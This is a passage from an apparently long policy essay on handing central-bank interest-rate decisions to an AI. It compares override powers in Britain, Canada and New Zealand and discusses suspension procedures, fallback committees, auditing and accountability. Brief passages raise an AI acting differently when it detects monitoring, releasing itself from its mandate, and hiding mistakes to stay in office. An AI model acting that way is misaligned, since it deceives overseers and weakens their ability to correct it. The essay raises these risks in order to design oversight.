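| Who acts | Governor-General, on the minister's advice | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Treasury, after consulting the governor |
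| What the order changes | The bank's economic objective | Monetary policy, in specific terms | Monetary policy, with the Bank's usual objectives suspended |
| Condition | None stated | A disagreement that consultation has not settled | Public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" |
| Duration | Up to 12 months, renewable | A period named in the directive | 3 months at most, or 28 days (not counting long recesses) if either House withholds approval |
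| Publicity | Published and presented to parliament, which can cancel it | Published at once, and before Parliament within 15 days | Laid before Parliament |

No government appears to have used any of these powers. A government answer in UKPOL's *Lord Barnett* (2014) confirmed that British ministers had not used theirs, even in the worst financial crisis in generations. Salib and Ghazaleh still describe the British power as "never-used" in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025). Lohmann would predict this, since the banker gives way before the government acts. Evidence given to the UK Parliament similarly describes the Treasury's powers of direction as a "spectre" in the background, and notes that American law has no equivalent.

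But a power that is too difficult to use would leave the same record. Alistair Darling, the chancellor during the crisis, felt unable to use a power to direct the Bank, apparently an older and more general one. He had heard only that "it might be legally possible", according to Hansard's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2012). Daly's *Central Bank Independence* suggests that political norms may also stop a Canadian minister from using an authority that the law clearly grants.

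The Canadian power came out of a public fight in 1961, when the Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne, and John Diefenbaker's government were criticising each other's policies. The government introduced a bill declaring Coyne's job vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate rejected it, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, would take the job only if the government clarified who had the last word. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don't Take It for Granted*, explain that people came to expect that a governor who received a directive would resign immediately.

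That expectation probably does much to deter ministers from issuing a directive. An AI would not resign in protest, and hardly anyone would mind if it did, so a legislature has to discourage overrides in some other way. Kronick and colleagues want the Canadian minister to bring any directive to the House of Commons as a motion before issuing it. Opposition parties could then question it, and markets could react before it took effect. They also consider allowing a directive only after inflation has missed its target for some time, and abolishing the power, since the government can already dismiss a governor for lack of "good behaviour". They reject abolition because a contested dismissal could drag on and unsettle the economy.

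Debating a directive before it takes effect suits a long-running disagreement about interest rates, but would waste days in a banking panic. It would also be dangerous if the directive ended a promise about a market price, because traders would act before the vote. The British sequence seems better for emergencies, since the order takes effect at once and lapses unless both Houses approve it.

Governments can also change policy more quietly, by changing the central bank's targets or remit. New Zealand's minister can issue new operational targets at any time, as long as they fit the bank's legal objective, and the British chancellor restates the Bank's remit at least once a year. Salib and Ghazaleh credit the British letters with making the system flexible and democratically legitimate. But a new target in an AI's mandate can change policy as much as an override can, so it needs the same publicity.

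New Zealand's finance minister can order the central bank to trade foreign currency and delay publishing the order if publicity would undermine it. But if the bank thinks the order conflicts with its legal objective, it can refuse until the government publicly changes that objective. The program around an AI policymaker could be stricter and reject any instruction that isn't in the public record.

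### Stopping the AI

The imaginary mandate lets the legislature suspend its terms in a war or a banking panic, but leaves open who decides that a panic has begun. Britain has not settled this either. No court has ruled on what "extreme economic circumstances" means, according to MNI's *Banks Helpless Against Any BOE Reserve Change*. The AI shouldn't decide, because it could release itself from its band. A finance minister shouldn't decide alone, because whoever can change the mandate still faces the temptation it removes from the policymaker.

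An economic emergency and a faulty AI call for different procedures for suspending the AI. In an emergency, the suspension should end on a fixed date, as in Britain, unless the legislature votes to renew it. A faulty AI should stay off until it passes new tests, because an automatic return would put it back in charge while still faulty. A minister who wanted lower rates would then have a reason to call every disagreement a fault, so an independent auditor should decide whether the AI is faulty. Meanwhile, a named official at the central bank could stop the AI immediately, but only until the next scheduled meeting.

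Something else then has to set the rate. Leaving it unchanged does little harm for a few weeks, but over a longer period policy becomes loose if expected inflation rises. Taylor's formula would adjust the rate, but with inflation at 4% and no output gap it gives 7%, which is above the mandate's ceiling and 14 quarter-point steps above a rate of 3.5%. An earlier version of the AI could take over immediately, but it might have the same fault.

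A human committee can handle situations nobody planned for. At Aave, people corrected the false price ceiling long before the software could have. The central bank could hold the rate until the next meeting and then let a committee decide, using the formula as a starting point.

### Could people still do the job?

Brunnermeier warns that once people depend on AI traders, an off switch may not be usable in practice. Switching them all off would interrupt their hedges halfway and remove most of the liquidity from the market. Human traders could not replace them, just as cash could not replace electronic payments if those were shut down. An AI that sets one number eight times a year is much easier to stop.

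The greater danger for a central bank is that its staff forget how to set the rate. Brunnermeier compares this kind of loss to the effect of GPS, which has made paper maps hard to buy and people worse at navigating without it. After an AI had made 80 decisions over ten years, few people at the central bank would ever have set a rate. The cost of an override would rise without anyone voting to raise it. If it reached 6.4 in the earlier example, the AI could ignore the legislature's wishes unless output fell by at least 10%.

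For financial markets, Brunnermeier proposes a separate venue where people keep trading, partly so that they keep their skills. A central bank could keep a committee that writes down its own preferred rate before seeing the AI's. The committee's rate could take effect at one randomly chosen meeting each year. That might mean one slightly worse decision a year, which seems worth accepting to know that the fallback works.

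A central bank could also lose access to the AI without anyone there switching it off. Suppose a government used export controls to make an AI company withdraw its best model for three weeks. A foreign central bank that relied on the model would lose it over a dispute it had no part in. If that bank held eight evenly spaced meetings a year, there would be about a 46% chance that one fell within those three weeks.

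Brunnermeier wants central banks to add a scenario to their stress tests in which a widely used model fails or its supplier abruptly withdraws it, to check whether banks can switch to a rival or fall back on an older version. An AI policymaker should have to pass the same test. A central bank could run the model on its own computers, perhaps using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to Brunnermeier, Chinese open-weight models have come close to the best at a fraction of the cost, although some governments would hesitate to let one set their interest rate. A substitute with the same objective might still set different rates, so the central bank should test it and name it publicly before it is needed.

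### What an AI offers instead of a career

Publishing reasons is the easiest part of a central bank's accountability for an AI to imitate. New Zealand's central bank must publish at least four reports a year explaining its approach, and a longer review at least every five years. An AI could publish reasons within seconds of each decision. But its explanation is another output of the model, as Brunnermeier points out, and may not describe what produced the decision.

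An auditor can get better evidence by replaying the AI's decision, which isn't possible with a human governor. If the central bank keeps a frozen copy of the model and a record of its inputs, the auditor can change one input and run the decision again. Suppose the AI raised the rate by a quarter of a point and gave wage growth of 5% as the reason. If it makes the same increase when the auditor changes wage growth to 3%, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the auditor should run each version many times.

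Hearings transfer less well to AI policymakers. The Bank of England's governor wrote that the Bank is formally accountable to Parliament's Treasury Select Committee (Bailey, 2025, *Correspondence between Mr Tice and the Bank*). Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that an algorithm can't defend a decision publicly or take responsibility for an error. A language model could in fact defend its decisions to a committee, but it would risk nothing by answering badly. Legislators would probably learn more from questioning whoever chose its objective. Hearings don't always restrain human policymakers either. At a conference held by the Hoover Institution (2026), the economist Luis Garicano argued that the European Central Bank had greatly expanded its activities despite a narrow mandate, and that the European Parliament's committees had been too weak to prevent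 it.

Committee votes show the public how much the members disagree. A central bank could run nine copies of its AI and publish the vote count, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a 9–0 vote would be poor evidence that the decision was right. Votes from different developers' models would be more informative. Human committees may also agree too readily. Marvin Barth, a market forecaster, told the Hoover Institution conference that the Fed under Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, had its lowest rate of dissent since 1951.

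Fixed terms, such as the seven years served by Canada's central bank governor, protect governors from politicians. A delegator could also give a version of a model a fixed term. But David Wilcox of the Peterson Institute warned at the same conference that such protection can be uneven. The law protects the Fed's governors from dismissal without cause more strongly than it protects the presidents of its regional banks, so a US president who appointed enough governors could get dissenting regional presidents removed. For an AI with a fixed term, the weak point would be the engineers who maintain it and the people who supply its data, because a politician could replace them without changing the model.

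An AI also lacks the concern for reputation, career and legal liability that Brunnermeier says restrains a human trader. Its record in handling invented crises could serve as a substitute. At a rate of one banking crisis every 43 years, a governor who serves seven years has about a 15% chance of facing even one, while an AI could be tested on thousands before taking office. But Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring, so good test results are weaker evidence than they look. Outsiders should write the crises and keep them secret until the test. Carolyn Wilkins, an economist at Princeton, similarly argued for outside evaluation of central banks, saying that no student should "set and grade their own exam".

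The threat of dismissal can make a central bank governor behave better, but switching off an AI only limits the damage once it has gone wrong. Training could make the AI want to stay in office, but it would then have a reason to hide its mistakes. Human central bankers don't always face much of a threat either. The Croaking Cassandra blog post *Thinking about the MPC* complains that one member of New Zealand's rate-setting committee gave no speeches or interviews in six and a half years, but governments still extended his term twice.

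### Whose name goes on the decision?

Aave's contractors disagreed about who was to blame for an update that no person had approved. Mustacchi wants central banks to keep a record of what an AI produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone questioned or overruled it, and who took responsibility for using it. Otherwise, responsibility spreads across models, technical teams and policymakers until nobody can tell who holds it. Mustacchi is writing about AI that advises people, but the argument is stronger for an AI that makes decisions itself, because a legislature can hold only people to account.

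Requiring an official's signature on every rate change would make a person liable for the AI's decisions, but would not necessarily give that person control over them. Brunnermeier argues that an official who can't understand a decision has to approve it blindly. He also expects people who have to approve things too often to start approving everything. Mustacchi agrees that oversight means little unless the people involved can understand the AI's output and reject it.

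With only eight decisions a year, an official would have time to study each one. The official would still have an incentive to sign, because one who wrongly overrules the AI takes all the blame, while one who signs a bad decision can blame the AI. Signing may even be the right choice. If the official is right in only four out of ten disagreements with the AI, and their mistakes are equally harmful, policy is better when the official always signs, which makes the signature a formality.

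It is hard to hold people accountable for individual rate decisions they don't understand, but they can understand the larger choices. A minister can answer for the objective and the band. The head of the central bank can answer for choosing the model, testing it and leaving it switched on, without knowing exactly why it picked 3.75% over 3.5%. Someone who expects to answer for every decision the AI makes also has good reason to ask for a narrower band and a human committee that still knows how to set the rate.
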